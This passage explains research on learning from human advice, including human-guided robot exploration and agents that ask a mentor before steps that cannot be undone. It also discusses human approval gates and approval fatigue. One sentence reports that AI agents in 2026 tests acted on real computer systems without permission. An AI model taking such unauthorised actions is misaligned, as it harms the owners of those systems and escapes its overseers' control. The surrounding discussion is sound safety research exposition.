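The agent learned the harder of two mazes faster and more reliably with good advice than without it. In the easier maze, where it could quickly find the way on its own, advice made no difference. When the adviser was right only half the time, the agent did about as well as one with no adviser. However, the adviser was a program that made random mistakes. People tend to repeat the same mistakes, which are harder for an agent to detect.

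Tracking agreement between the adviser and the network was less useful than Lin and colleagues had hoped. It slightly slowed learning when the advice was perfect and did not clearly help when the advice was poor. Disagreement shows that either the adviser or the network is wrong, but not which, and early in training it is usually the network.

*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) presents human-guided exploration, a method that uses unreliable advice without deciding how far to trust it. People influence only where a robot explores. They say which of two situations the robot has reached is closer to the goal, and the method uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn their answers into an estimate of distance. The robot usually returns to a promising situation and tries random actions from there.

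The robot then learns from what happened, without using the human judgements. Suppose it tries to put a block on the top shelf but leaves it on the bottom one. The failed attempt still shows how to put a block on the bottom shelf, so the robot can train on it as an example of that. As it reaches more places, it collects more actions with known results. A wrong human judgement may send the robot to explore the wrong place, but it can't change the recorded results.

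Torne and colleagues collected 2,678 judgements about a simulated kitchen task from 109 non-experts in 13 countries. Most people needed less than two minutes to give the recommended 30 judgements. The simulated robot learned the task from these judgements, and learned it better than it did from a simple program's judgements. In other simulations, adding a lot of random error to the judgements slowed learning but didn't prevent it. A real robot that started from five demonstrations learned to pick up and place an object with about 130 judgements over 20 hours.

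When people gave feedback less often, the robot needed fewer judgements in total but more exploratory attempts. Torne and colleagues suggest asking for feedback less often in simulations, where attempts are quick, and more often with a real robot, where they are slow.

This division of work makes good use of people and tests, but it depends on the robot being able to recognise when it has reached its goal. A program can check whether a block is on a shelf, but not whether a letter of condolence is tactful. For the letter, a person would have to decide what counts as success as well as where to look for it, and any bias in their judgement could affect what the system learns.

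### Asking before a step that can't be undone

A robot in a simulation can try again after a mistake. In the greenhouse, a 2% risk of disease may seem acceptable for one trial, but over 50 such trials the chance of at least one outbreak is 64%. If an outbreak would destroy the greenhouse, choosing better feeds afterwards can't make up for it. In several tests in 2026, AI agents acted on real computer systems without permission, so developers can't assume that a test will affect only what it is meant to.

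Most theories of learning by trial and error assume that a system can recover from any mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple example to show why this assumption matters. An agent has two actions, one that leads to high rewards forever and one that leads to low rewards forever. It can find out which is which only by trying one, and it can't undo that choice. No learning method can guarantee a good result here without outside information.

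Plaut and colleagues let an agent ask a mentor, who shows it how the mentor would act in its situation. The agent first works out what it would do by itself, then looks for a similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If it finds one, it takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and copies the mentor's action. It also asks occasionally in familiar situations, to keep improving its own choices.

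This works only if an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot usually have a similar risk of being cancer. If the risk rose sharply at 3 mm, the agent would need a measure of similarity that treated the two spots as different.

Under this and some more technical assumptions, they prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and that the agent needs to ask less and less often. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), proved that asking can bring the total chance of catastrophe towards zero, instead of only the average chance per step. This matters because a tiny risk at each step can add up to near-certain disaster. To keep the total low, the agent applies a stricter standard of similarity the longer it expects to operate.

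The guarantee is only as good as the mentor. If the mentor would make a fatal mistake, the agent may copy it. The agent may also have to ask very often. If n numbers describe each situation and the agent takes T steps, the limit on its questions grows roughly in proportion to:

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Ignoring constants, Plaut and colleagues' method would need about 32,000 questions over a million steps (3% of steps) if one number describes the situation, and about 530,000 (53%) if it takes ten. Describing the situation of a surgical robot or a program with access to a company's files would take far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues say their method isn't ready for practical use, though they think it would need fewer questions if it could start with existing data.

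The agent also has to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, and no one knows how to build a system that does. Language models are particularly unreliable at this, as GPT-4.1's confident mistakes with the lookalike puzzle pieces showed.

A developer can require human approval for certain actions, such as deleting files or sending money, however confident the agent is. The agent then doesn't have to judge what is unfamiliar, but the developer has to anticipate the dangerous actions. This approach also produces many unnecessary requests, and people who approve hundreds of harmless ones may stop reading them carefully.
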